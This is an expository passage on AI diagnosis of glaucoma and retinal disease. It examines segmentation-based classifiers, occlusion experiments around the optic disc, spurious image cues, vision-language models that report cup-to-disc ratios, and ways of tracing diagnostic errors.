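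The two-stage system needs outlines as well as diagnoses, and how long these take to draw depends on the structure. The REFUGE specialists drew one ellipse for the disc and one for the cup, which was quick enough for seven of them to each outline all 1,200 photographs. Tracing hundreds of drusen, or 15 types of tissue in an OCT slice, takes far longer.

A fair test of the retrained two-stage system in the Spectralis experiment would compare it with a direct network retrained using the same amount of expert time. If a slice took 20 minutes to outline, the 527 slices would have taken about 176 hours. If an ophthalmologist could check a scan and its notes in five minutes, the same time would have produced about 2,100 Spectralis scans with referral labels. (Both times are guesses.) A direct network retrained on those scans might well have done as well as the two-stage system. But a hospital that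 has just bought a new scanner does not have 2,100 old scans from it with records of what later happened to the patients, while it can outline slices within weeks. The two-stage design is therefore most useful when diagnoses are scarce or slow to arrive, and loses much of that advantage when a hospital's records already contain thousands of them.

With unlimited data, the two-stage classifier's remaining error depends on how completely the mask or markers capture the disease. The Moorfields team chose its 15 tissue labels to distinguish the diagnoses that decide a referral, so the direct network had little additional information to use. Drusen size and pigment fully separate early from intermediate AMD because experts used them to define those stages, but they only partly determine whose disease will get worse. The cup-to-disc ratio captures even less of what doctors mean by glaucoma.

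A more detailed mask can reduce this loss. De Fauw and colleagues note that their map allows only one label per point, which may not be enough for diseases such as glaucoma, where the condition of the nerve fibre layer matters. They suggest giving each point several labels, or adding channels for qualities that vary by degree, such as inflammation. Each addition would bring the map closer to the original scan, and the accuracy closer to what a direct classifier could achieve. But clinicians would have more to check, and a number for inflammation at every point is much harder to judge against the scan than an outline of fluid.

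## Experiments that remove parts of the image or the measurements

A program that diagnoses only from a mask cannot use anything the mask leaves out. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

information about the disease in the mask ≤ information about the disease in the photograph

Suppose that 200 eyes have identical outlines of the cup and disc, with a VCDR of 0.60, and that half of them have glaucoma. The photographs show a gap in the nerve fibre layer in 70 of the 100 eyes with glaucoma and 10 of the 100 healthy ones. A classifier that receives the photographs and reports glaucoma whenever there is a gap will be right about 160 eyes. A classifier that receives only the outlines has 200 identical inputs, so it will be right about 100 eyes on average. The presence or absence of a gap provides about 0.3 of the one bit of information needed to determine each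 diagnosis, and the outlines provide none.

The inequality does not give the amount a real mask loses, so researchers hide part of the photograph or withhold a measurement and see how much worse the diagnosis gets.

### Hiding the optic disc

In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc* (2021), Hemelings, Elen and colleagues tested how much a network can learn about glaucoma from the retina around the disc. They used photographs from a glaucoma clinic in Leuven, Belgium. One set of 13,551 was labelled with doctors' diagnoses, based on the disc, visual field tests and other examinations. An overlapping set of 23,930 was labelled with VCDRs that specialists estimated while examining the patients.

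The team blacked out a circle centred on the disc, varying its width from 10% to 60% of the photograph's width. The disc is about 23% as wide as the photograph, so the largest circle was about 2.6 times as wide as the disc. They also tried blacking out everything except the circle. For each version, they trained new networks and tested them on other patients' photographs with the same part blacked out.

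| What the network received | AUC for glaucoma | Variation in VCDR explained |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.94 | 77% |
| Only the area outside the largest circle | 0.88 | 37% |
| Only a dot at the centre of the disc, 1% of the photograph's width | 0.67 | 1% |

The 0.88 comes from the paper's abstract; its results section gives 0.87. In the last column, 100% would mean the network predicted every ratio exactly, and 0% would mean it did no better than predicting the average ratio for everyone.

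The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 as the circle grew from 20% to 30% of the width and covered the edge of the disc. After that it hardly changed. The VCDR predictions kept getting worse as the circle grew, which makes sense because the VCDR is a measurement of the disc. In the reverse experiment, the model predicted the VCDR as well from the central 30% of the photograph as from the whole photograph.

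A network can estimate the VCDR without seeing the cup or the disc. Its average error was 0.142, compared with 0.079 with the whole photograph and 0.19 for always answering the average, 0.67. This confirms the worry that a network that outputs a ratio without drawing outlines can get some of its accuracy from other parts of the eye.

Hemelings and colleagues retrained the networks because a network trained only on images without a black circle may respond to the circle itself. Their results suggest that this happens. When they hid the disc from the original VCDR network without retraining it, a circle of 20% reduced the explained variation to zero, but a circle of 60% left 17%. The larger circle removes more information, so the network probably did worse with the smaller one because it misinterpreted the circle, perhaps as part of the disc.

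But a retrained network shows only that the rest of the photograph contains information about glaucoma, not that the original network used it. The test without retraining is better evidence about the original network, despite its flaw. For glaucoma, the AUC without retraining was never more than 0.03 below the AUC with retraining, so the original network could evidently rank patients fairly well from the area outside the disc.

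### Nerve fibres or age

Ophthalmologists know several signs of glaucoma besides cup size. *Precision Medicine in Glaucoma* lists thinning of the nerve fibre layer, bleeding at the disc, vessels shifted towards the nose, and atrophy of the tissue beside the disc. Networks can detect at least some of these in photographs. *Peripapillary atrophy classification using CNN deep learning for glaucoma screening* reports AUCs of 0.83 to 0.89 for detecting the atrophy.

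Bleeding and atrophy probably explain little of the Leuven result, because they lie at or near the edge of the disc. The largest circle extended about 0.8 disc widths beyond that edge and would have hidden most of them, yet the AUC was about the same as with the 30% circle. Hemelings and colleagues favour the nerve fibre layer, which spreads across the retina, as the explanation. When they averaged heat maps over all the test photographs, the bright areas lay above and below the disc on the temple side, where the layer is thickest and glaucoma most often damages it. Doctors can see such damage in photographs only after about half the layer has gone, so a network might detect damage that they miss.

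Age is another possible explanation for the network's performance. None of the photographs of people under 20 came from patients with glaucoma, compared with 82% of those of people aged 80 or over. Ranking the photographs by age group alone would give an AUC of about 0.78, calculated from the paper's figures for each group. The team acknowledge that fundus photographs contain a lot of information about age, but argue that the network used it only to a limited degree because its performance was higher than the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma. That argument is weak because an AUC and a correlation are on different scales.

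The result for the dot at the centre of the disc adds to the doubt. The dot was only about five pixels wide in the network's input, too small to show the edge of the cup, but the network still achieved an AUC of 0.67. It may have responded to the paleness of a damaged disc or to a yellow tint from an ageing lens.

Age does not explain the VCDR result as easily. Its correlation with the ratio was 0.29, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variation, whereas the network's predictions explained 37% with the disc hidden. Something else outside the disc must therefore be related to the size of the cup, and the nerve fibre layer is a good candidate.

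The paper's findings are strong evidence that the photograph outside the disc helps predict who has glaucoma, but weaker evidence that the network detects damage there. The paper goes further and calls them irrefutable evidence that networks can detect glaucoma outside the disc. The result carried over to REFUGE, where the AUC was 0.87 with whole photographs and 0.80 with the largest circle hidden. But a network that relied on age would also do well on REFUGE if the patients with glaucoma there were also older. Comparing patients of the same age would help show whether the network detects damage or relies on age.

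In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs labelled by five experts, and found almost no diagnostic information outside the disc. The AUC was 0.58 when they cut out the disc along its outline and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, when they cut out a rectangle around it. But their network reached only 0.68 even with whole photographs, and they had about a tenth as many photographs as the Leuven team, so it may have had too few examples to learn faint signs. The labels may matter too, because if the experts judged the photographs mainly by the disc, the rest of each photograph would predict their diagnoses poorly.

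### When losing information helps

A mask of the cup and disc discards real evidence of disease if the network was detecting damaged nerve fibres. If it was detecting age, the mask may help by stopping the program from treating old people as ill. Age does raise the risk of glaucoma, but a doctor already knows the patient's age and may count it twice if the program's result also reflects it.

Some of what a mask removes has no medical meaning. In *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) noticed that the round visible area in FIVES, a public dataset, was slightly larger in photographs of healthy eyes. Its radius was usually 990 to 996 pixels, compared with about 975 to 985 for glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. When they trimmed every photograph to the same area, the accuracy of RETFound, the foundation model for retinal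 images, fell from 0.927 to 0.806. Three other networks lost 6 to 8 percentage points. Trimming also removes a thin strip of retina, but that strip seems unlikely to have held enough evidence of disease to explain these drops.

Li and colleagues also built a classifier that receives only measurements of the blood vessels and their immediate surroundings. On the trimmed FIVES photographs it was less accurate than RETFound, at 0.766 with vessels outlined by experts and 0.724 with automatic outlines. They then tested FIVES-trained classifiers on 45 photographs from another dataset, 15 each of healthy eyes, glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. The four image networks classified 33% to 36% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. The measurement-based classifier was correct on 73%, or 78% when it also received an estimate of how oxygen-rich the blood looked.

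The comparison favours the measurements, because they came from expert outlines in both datasets and the team had left out colour measurements that differed between the two. The team also kept the image networks' internal features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that discarding most of the photograph can help when the camera changes.

Accuracy at one hospital cannot show whether a classifier relies on useful evidence or a spurious cue. Sourget's team blacked out a rectangle around the lungs in chest X-rays and trained networks on what remained. These networks detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85. A radiology resident who looked at X-rays with the lungs blacked out found only two of the 35 conditions present. On X-rays from another source, networks trained without the lungs reached an AUC of only 0.58 for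 fluid around the lungs, compared with 0.72 for networks trained on whole images.

A network restricted to the right region may still use the wrong feature there. Sourget and colleagues showed their network only the optic disc and slightly enlarged the visible region in one of the two diagnostic groups. The AUC rose to 1.0, so the network was evidently very sensitive to the size of the region, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

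A model can perform well from the disc alone if it has enough training data. *A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening*, which describes a later model from the Leuven group, reports excellent results on photographs cropped closely around the disc. The signs farther out may therefore be useful but not essential.

### Adding the anatomy back

*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, from November 2026, adds anatomical information to a classifier instead of removing it. The initial classifier averages the probabilities from three networks that classify whole photographs into nine diagnoses. The team then added a specialist network for glaucoma, myopia and healthy eyes. Its inputs are a close-up of the disc in three layers (brightness, a map of the vessels, and a map of the disc and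 cup) and nine numbers, including the vertical, horizontal and area cup-to-disc ratios.

The combined system leaves the other six diagnoses alone. For these three, it averages the specialist's opinion with that of the original networks:

new probability = total for the three diagnoses × (original share + specialist's share) / 2

Suppose the original networks give glaucoma 0.5, healthy 0.3 and myopia 0.1, a total of 0.9. Glaucoma's share is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. If the specialist gives glaucoma 0.2 and healthy 0.7, glaucoma's share falls to 0.34, healthy's rises to 0.47, and the diagnosis changes from glaucoma to healthy.

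All these classifiers learned from photographs taken in Bangladesh. The team planned to test them on REFUGE, and registered the hypothesis, the measure and the criterion for success before computing any predictions. Registering these first makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, although the hypothesis came from results on two other datasets. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The team expected 1,200 photographs, but its copy of REFUGE had diagnoses for only 800, 80 of which showed glaucoma.

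| On 800 REFUGE photographs | Original networks | With the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| Sensitivity | 0.975 | 0.950 |
| Specificity | 0.238 | 0.411 |
| AUC | 0.807 | 0.885 |

The gain in balanced accuracy was 0.074, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.095, so the test met its criterion. But the system would still be useless for screening at this threshold, because it flagged 500 of the 800 eyes, and 424 of those were healthy. On new photographs from the Bangladeshi collection, its specificity had been 0.927.

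Much of the problem comes from the threshold. With a threshold that correctly classified 90% of the healthy REFUGE eyes, the system would have detected 70% of the eyes with glaucoma, compared with 40% for the original networks. To choose such a threshold, a clinic would need local photographs with known diagnoses.

The gains were only 0.02 to 0.03 on three other datasets. On one of them, G1020, neither version ranked eyes much better than chance. The specialist alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.755 on REFUGE, better than the combined system, but it did worse on the Bangladeshi photographs. As with the vessel measurements, a narrower view of the eye did worse on familiar photographs and better on unfamiliar ones.

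### Which input mattered

To find out where the gain came from, the team retrained the specialist several times with different inputs. The table shows the gain in balanced accuracy over the original networks, averaged over three rounds of training.

| What the specialist received | Gain on REFUGE | Average gain on four glaucoma datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Everything except the cup-to-disc numbers | 0.076 | 0.039 |
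| Everything except the vessel map | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| An ordinary colour close-up of the disc | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Everything except the disc and cup map | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| The whole photograph, with no anatomy | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Adding a fourth network that took the whole photograph as input made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from adding another network. Removing the disc and cup map eliminated most of the gain. Removing the numbers slightly improved the results, but the improvement is small enough to be chance.

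The cup-to-disc ratio may still be relevant to glaucoma. The software calculates the ratios from the disc and cup map, so they contain no information that the map lacks. The network could be computing something like a ratio from the map, or using the shape of the rim, which the ratios describe only crudely. The ratios were a poor substitute for the map, perhaps partly because the VCDR errors were large even on photographs from the dataset used to train the segmentation network. The team did not measure these errors on REFUGE.

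The experiment also does not show whether the full specialist used the numbers when it had them, because each version in the table is a separately trained network. A network trained without the numbers may have learned to do without them, even if the full specialist relies on them heavily.

### Displayed measurements and used measurements

A program can display a correct measurement that it didn't use to make its diagnosis. Suppose it shows a VCDR of 0.72 and reports glaucoma. A doctor measures the disc, also gets 0.72, and so trusts the diagnosis more. But if the network based its diagnosis on signs of age, the doctor has checked a number that the network didn't use.

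When a classifier receives only what the program displays, as in DeepSeeNet and De Fauw and colleagues' OCT system, its output can depend only on that. This guarantee covers only the classifier's actual input. If software also calculated the volume of fluid from De Fauw's tissue map and printed it beside the referral, the network that classifies the map might still not have used volume. The guarantee also doesn't prevent leakage, where a grade reflects more than the feature it names.

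At the other extreme, some networks trained to both segment and diagnose cannot use the mask they display for the diagnosis. *HyFormer-Net* (2025) describes one for breast ultrasound, which makes its diagnosis from features at the end of the encoder and produces its mask later, at the end of the decoder.

When the classifier receives something else along with the measurements, it is harder to tell whether the measurements decide the diagnosis, contribute a little, or do nothing. SegImgNet, which has branches for the photograph and the mask, and the November 2026 specialist are examples. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes similar bypasses in concept bottleneck models, where an unrestricted summary of the image reaches the final step alongside the named features.

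One way to find out is to switch off the bypass. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace its contents with something that does not depend on the image, such as an average over the training images, and count how often the answer stays the same:

independence score = cases with the same answer / all cases

If 600 of 1,000 answers are unchanged, the score is 0.6. In the experiments with face photographs and handwritten digits, models trained only for accuracy relied on the bypass even when the named features were enough for the task. Penalising this reliance during training made the models depend more on the named features, and in one comparison on faces it reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler method, randomly switching off the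 whole bypass during training so that the model learns to work without it.

The score can be misleading when most patients are healthy. If 95% of patients are healthy and both versions of a program classify nearly everyone as healthy, the score will be close to 1 even if the program detects every case of disease through the bypass. Developers should therefore also report the score separately for patients whom the full program diagnoses as ill.

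*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test on models that identify birds, trying to reconstruct each model's answers from its displayed scores alone. The reconstruction failed for models that also pass unnamed internal features to the final step, so those models must use something they do not display. Success would have been harder to interpret, because if nearly everyone with glaucoma has a high VCDR, one could predict most of a program's diagnoses from the ratio even if the program never used it.

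Researchers can also edit the image. *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) gives three examples in which making the vessels more twisted raised a classifier's probability of diabetic retinopathy from below 0.17 to above 0.93. Li's team instead used software to find lesions and paint over them. RETFound's accuracy fell only from 0.806 to 0.803, and it still detected 83% of the diabetic retinopathy. Even an accurate lesion map shown beside this classifier would probably have misled readers about how it reached most of its diagnoses, although the software may have left some lesions visible.

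Edits can change more than intended. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (Menten, 2026) found that a common type of editing often altered OCT scans so much that they appeared to show a different person. Even a perfect edit does not isolate the displayed measurement's effect on the diagnosis. Enlarging the cup in a photograph may both raise the VCDR and make a glaucoma diagnosis more likely, even though the program calculates the two separately.

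The most direct test changes only the measurement and keeps the photograph the same. For the November 2026 system, a researcher could replace the VCDR of 0.60 with 0.75 and see whether the predicted probability of glaucoma changes, then alter the disc and cup map and check again. The altered input would contradict the photograph, so a large change might make the network behave oddly, as the black circles did. Changes about as large as the disagreements between experts would be less likely to cause this. They would also show whether the diagnosis depends on differences that a doctor might reasonably want to correct.

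## Tests of vision-language models that state measurements in words

Some vision-language models, which link images with text, can report "the vertical cup-to-disc ratio is large" for a photograph without outlining the cup or dividing its height by the disc's. This is worded like a measurement, but the reader gets no mask to compare with the photograph, and often no number. As with a network that estimates the VCDR directly, the model may not have located the cup. Eyes with glaucoma usually have large cups, so a model that recognised glaucoma by some other sign could add the sentence about the cup and usually be right.

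### How GlaucomaMarker learns its sentences

Public collections of eye photographs rarely come with text that describes each optic disc. Nabil, Siraz and colleagues (2026), in *GlaucomaMarker*, produced such text from existing masks:

1. Measure. Software calculates 11 markers from an expert's mask. They are the vertical, horizontal and area cup-to-disc ratios, the share of the disc that the rim occupies, the rim's thickness at the top and at the bottom, the difference between those two, and four measures of the shape of the disc and cup.
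2. Sort into ranges. A VCDR below 0.30 is "very small", 0.30 to 0.40 "small", 0.40 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.60 to 0.75 "large", and anything higher "very large".
3. Write. Each range of each marker has one fixed sentence. With one sentence for glaucoma and one for a healthy eye, that makes 48.
4. Train. One network turns a photograph into a list of 512 numbers, and another does the same for a sentence. Contrastive training adjusts both networks until a photograph's list resembles the lists of its own sentences and differs from the others.

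Given a new photograph, the model picks the most similar sentence for each marker. It calculates the diagnosis separately:

probability of glaucoma = e^g / (e^g + e^h)

Here g is the photograph's similarity to the glaucoma sentence and h is its similarity to the healthy one. If g is 0.5 and h is 0.1, the probability of glaucoma is 0.60. The marker sentences do not appear in the formula, so the model displays its measurements but does not use them to calculate this probability.

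Nabil and colleagues stress that a reader can trace every sentence to the pixels behind it, but this is true only of the training sentences, because a new photograph has no mask to trace a sentence to. They also found that their software's VCDRs differed from published expert values by only 0.0012 on average, but this tests the software that wrote the training sentences, not the model that reads photographs.

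### Better diagnoses than readings

The team built two versions, one from RETFound and one from FLAIR, an existing model trained on retinal photographs paired with descriptions of diseases. They tested both on patients from Wake Forest University School of Medicine in North Carolina. On 374 eyes, 139 of them with glaucoma, the FLAIR version had an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.848 for the original FLAIR, the best of seven existing models. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.023 to 0.093, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

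The team tested the readings on 444 photographs of eyes whose true values for five markers came from OCT scans. They calculated the share of eyes in each range that a model read correctly, then averaged these shares so that a model could not score well by always choosing the most common range.

| | RETFound version | FLAIR version | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, AUC | 0.858 | 0.905 | 0.500 |
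| VCDR, five ranges | 0.354 | 0.384 | 0.200 |
| Rim's share of the disc, four ranges | 0.427 | 0.466 | 0.250 |
| Disc height relative to width, three ranges | 0.338 | 0.196 | 0.333 |
| Average over all five markers | 0.354 | 0.332 | 0.257 |

Both versions did better than the five earlier vision-language models, which averaged 0.251 to 0.285, but still chose the wrong sentence about two-thirds of the time.

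OCT places the edge of the disc slightly differently from a grader looking at a photograph, which could explain some of the errors, but not the results on Drishti-GS, where the true values came from masks of the photographs. The RETFound version scored 0.405 for VCDR there, compared with 0.680 on new photographs from the same sources as its training data. The change of source evidently caused much of this drop.

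The score of 0.680 is respectable. The segmentation network in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* had an average VCDR error of 0.080 on familiar photographs. If the true ratios were spread evenly across a range 0.20 wide, errors of that size would put about 60% of eyes in the correct range. An error of 0.045, typical of better programs, would put about 78% there. Choosing a sentence may therefore be roughly as accurate as drawing a mediocre mask on familiar photographs, although a doctor can see where a mask is wrong.

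The readings were least accurate in the middle of the scale. Averaged over the markers, the FLAIR version read 58% of eyes correctly in the lowest and highest ranges but 10% in the ranges between. It put 88% of its readings in those outer ranges, which contained fewer than half of the true values. A VCDR of 0.60, a common threshold for suspecting glaucoma, is the border between two middle ranges, so the stated VCDR is likely to be least reliable near the value used to decide on a referral.

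### Reading the eye or repeating the diagnosis

Suppose that 80 of 100 eyes with glaucoma have large cups, and 20 of 100 healthy eyes do. A model that diagnoses every eye correctly, and reports a large cup if and only if it finds glaucoma, will be right about the cup in 160 of the 200 eyes. But among the healthy eyes, it gives the same answer whatever the size of the cup.

Nabil and colleagues based a control on this idea. They turned each reading into a graded score and calculated its correlation with the true range separately for healthy eyes and for eyes with glaucoma. They also compared the score with the probability of glaucoma that the model gave.

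| Reading | With the model's own glaucoma probability | With the truth, healthy eyes | With the truth, glaucoma eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCDR, FLAIR version, Wake Forest | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| VCDR, RETFound version, Wake Forest | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| VCDR, RETFound version, Drishti-GS | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Area ratio, RETFound version, Wake Forest | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Rim asymmetry, RETFound version, Drishti-GS | 0.90 | −0.24 | −0.13 |

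The vertical cup-to-disc ratio (VCDR) passes the test, but rim asymmetry, the difference in thickness between the top and bottom of the rim, fails. The model's asymmetry reading follows its diagnosis almost perfectly and shows no sign of tracking the actual asymmetry in the eye. Only nine training photographs showed moderate or marked asymmetry, so the model had few examples to learn from. Nabil and colleagues do not count rim asymmetry as a measured marker, but the model still reports it in a sentence worded as confidently as the rest.

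The control holds the true diagnosis constant but not the model's predicted probability of glaucoma. A healthy eye with a large cup can look somewhat glaucomatous, so the model may give it a higher probability than other healthy eyes. A VCDR sentence that only restated this probability would then correlate with cup size among healthy eyes and pass the test. The high correlations in the table's first column make this a real possibility. A stricter control would compare eyes with nearly the same predicted probability and check whether the stated VCDR still correlated with the true ratio.

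When the team trained the RETFound version without marker sentences, its average reading score on Drishti-GS fell from 0.385 to 0.244, below the guessing level of 0.286. When they instead shuffled the marker sentences among the photographs, the score was 0.300. The model had therefore learned something from sentences that matched the photographs. Its diagnoses were equally good with all three versions of the training text.

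The FLAIR results are less reassuring, because a version trained only on the two diagnosis sentences scored about as well on the five markers as the full version (0.344 against 0.332). It was better on the rim's share of the disc (0.511 against 0.466) and worse on VCDR (0.317 against 0.384). FLAIR itself was close to guessing on both, so training on diagnoses must have produced most of this ability. The model probably learned to associate glaucomatous eyes with any sentence that describes damage. On VCDR, the diagnosis-only version achieved nearly two-thirds of the full version's advantage over guessing without being trained on the ratio of any eye. The comparison is rough, because the two versions also drew their training examples differently.

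### Asking the model to point

A model could support its sentence by marking where the finding is. *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Fecso, Morano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 general-purpose models, all free to download, could tell if each finding was present and locate it. The test used RetinaGroundBench, a set of 815 OCT slices on which ophthalmologists drew 4,537 boxes around 13 kinds of finding.

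They scored the boxes with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's boxes that are right) and recall (the share of the experts' boxes that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half of a model's boxes are right but it finds only a quarter of the lesions, its F1 is 0.33. Models often draw several small boxes over one lesion, so the team merged overlapping boxes before comparing them with the experts' boxes.

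The best general-purpose model had an average F1 of 0.237. About 48% of its boxes were right, but it found only about 17% of the lesions. RetGrounder, which the team trained on retinal scans, reached 0.339. When ophthalmologists marked 84 of the slices a second time, even their boxes matched the old ones with an F1 of only 0.410, compared with 0.312 for RetGrounder on the same slices. Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how people group scattered lesions such as drusen.

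RetGrounder classified drusen as present or absent with a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, but its F1 for locating them was 0.287, and for locating reticular pseudodrusen it was 0.085. A correct "drusen present" answer is therefore poor evidence that a model can locate the drusen. For fibrosis (scar tissue), RetGrounder was near chance on presence but had an F1 of 0.475 for location. The benchmark scores the two tasks separately, so even a correctly placed box does not prove that the model's "yes" was based on that area.

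Fecso and colleagues point out that a doctor can dismiss a false box at a glance, while a lesion that the model misses has no box to check. Training on boxes also raised the balanced accuracy of yes-or-no answers from 56.8% to 63.7% in the model that became RetGrounder, before the team added any training on questions and answers.

The team left out closed commercial models, partly because most do not produce boxes directly and hospitals would have to send patients' scans over the internet to use them. The benchmark therefore does not measure how well the strongest models perform.

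### Language models that supply the numbers

General-purpose models have mostly done poorly in tests on eye markers. *LMOD+* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 open models, and the best reached only 58% accuracy in screening for eye diseases. On drusen, many scored 50% because they gave the same answer for every image. Two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, did little better than chance at flagging photographs with a vertical cup-to-disc ratio above 0.6. General-purpose models also seem to be weak at measurement more broadly. In *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026), the best model at estimating volumes from medical images, GPT-5.4, scored 41 out of 100, and extra medical training did not reliably help other models. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may understate what is now possible.

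In *RetiBridge* (2025, later revised), Gao, Qin and colleagues trained a language model to write reports containing measurements. They used 15,611 pairs of fundus photographs and OCT scans from UK Biobank, with 31 measurements from each scan and six from each photograph, including the VCDR. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a report for each pair from the images, measurements and diagnosis. RetiBridge then learned to produce similar reports from the images alone.

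For the revised version of the paper, another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the reports against the true measurements. It gave RetiBridge 78 out of 100 for numerical accuracy and gave o3, working without the measurements, 58. RetiBridge's diagnoses were no better than o3's, with an average F1 over the diagnostic categories of 0.23 compared with 0.25 for o3. Some categories, such as high blood pressure and Alzheimer's disease, would be hard for anyone to diagnose from the eye.

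A score of 78 is difficult to interpret. The OCT measurements came from whole scans and include volumes and thicknesses across the macula, but RetiBridge receives only the central slice, so it must infer some measurements of tissue outside that slice. Many people have similar retinal thicknesses, so typical values would often be nearly right. RetiBridge may also have learned which numbers usually accompany which disease, because o3 was given the diagnosis when it wrote the training reports. The within-diagnosis control would help test this, since a model that reported typical values for each disease would show no correlation with the true values among patients who share a diagnosis.

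There is better evidence that RetiBridge's scan-processing network captures real measurements. After further training to predict the 31 OCT values, the network explained 71% of their variation, compared with 66% for RETFound. But this result doesn't show whether the numbers that the language model writes are accurate.

A written finding is easier to check when it names a location. *Glaucoma Detection and Structured OCT Report Generation* describes a model that writes sentences stating which sectors around the disc have a thin nerve fibre layer. A clinician can compare each sentence with the thickness that the scanner's software measured in that sector.

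### Calling a segmentation tool

A language model can use other programs to take measurements instead of taking them itself. *EH-Benchmark Ophthalmic Hallucination Benchmark and Agent-Driven Top-Down Traceable Reasoning Workflow* (2025) describes a system in which a language model chooses which programs to run for each question. One program outlines the optic cup and disc and calculates the cup-to-disc ratio. Another part of the system retrieves clinical guidelines, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, describes EyeAgent, which coordinates dozens of such tools across many types of eye image. RetSAM, which produces 30 or more measurements per photograph, could serve as another tool of this kind.

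This division of labour suits language models. According to the review *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding*, they are more reliable at combining clinical information than at interpreting an eye image on its own. The ratio will still reflect any errors the segmentation program makes, including those caused by a new camera.

A model can also output a measurement together with its endpoints. *Beyond Discrete Tokens* (2026) presents HAD-VLM, which links each length it reports to the coordinates of two caliper marks on the image. A VCDR would need only four points, the top and bottom of the cup and of the disc.

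Suppose that a doctor measures a VCDR of 0.60 and a system has reported a higher one:

| What the system provides | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|
| "The vertical cup-to-disc ratio is large" (GlaucomaMarker) | Whether the true ratio falls in that range |
| "0.68" in a written report (RetiBridge) | The size of the error, but not its cause |
| A box around a finding (RetGrounder) | Whether the finding is there, but not its exact measurements |
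| "0.68" with four marked points | Which edge is in the wrong place |
| "0.68" with the mask from a segmentation tool | The whole outline, the division, and whether the model copied the result correctly |

Only the last option separates the measurement from the written answer. If the tool's record shows 0.60 and the answer gives 0.68, the language model made the mistake. If both show 0.68, the doctor can look for a misplaced edge in the mask.

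The diagnosis may still not depend on the ratio, particularly if the language model also receives the photograph. Researchers could test this by replacing 0.68 with 0.45 in the tool's reply. Changing only the measurement is easier here than with most of the classifiers described earlier, because it reaches the model as text. A model that repeated the false 0.45 and still diagnosed glaucoma might have found good evidence elsewhere in the photograph, or it might be reporting the ratio without using it. Repeating the test on many eyes, including some whose only sign of glaucoma is a large cup, would help distinguish these explanations.

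## Tracing and correcting errors through the measurements

When a direct classifier gets a diagnosis wrong, a reviewer has only the photograph, the answer and perhaps a heat map. A system that computes its diagnosis from a mask also leaves a record of each step, so the reviewer can check the steps in order for the first one that failed.

### One disputed referral, five possible faults

Suppose a program reports a VCDR of 0.70 for a man's right eye and refers him for suspected glaucoma, because its limit is 0.65. The reference standard says that the eye is healthy. Any of five faults could explain the conflict:

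| Fault | What the reviewer finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bad image | Glare hides the lower edge of the cup, and the reviewer can't place it either | Take another photograph |
| Wrong mask | The photograph is clear, but the outline of the cup runs 20 pixels past its lower edge, making it 140 pixels high instead of 120 in a disc of 200 | Redraw the edge, which gives 0.60 and no referral, and add similar eyes to the training set |
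| Wrong measurement | The outlines are right, with a cup 120 pixels high and 140 wide in a round disc of 200, but the software divided the widths | Correct the software and recalculate every patient's ratio |
| Wrong decision rule | The ratio really is 0.70, but the disc is unusually large and the rim is healthy all the way round | Use a rule that allows for the size of the disc |
| Wrong reference label | The ratio is 0.70, the rim is thin at the bottom, and a visual field test shows matching loss of sight | Correct the label and keep the referral |

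The classifier can make more than one error on the same eye, so the reviewer should recalculate the diagnosis after each correction. In the fourth case, a doctor could also get the right diagnosis by shrinking the cup in the mask until the ratio fell below 0.65, but that would put a false measurement in the patient's record, and the rule would still fail on the next large disc. The ratio can also mislead in short-sighted eyes, according to *Automatic detection of glaucoma via fundus imaging and artificial intelligence* (2022).

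Wrong labels can be common. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* searched its 5,318 training photographs for exact copies and found 464 groups of identical images labeled with more than one diagnosis. It removed all 942 images in these groups because the correct labels were unknown. Anyone using those labels to find a program's mistakes would have spent some of their time investigating correct diagnoses.

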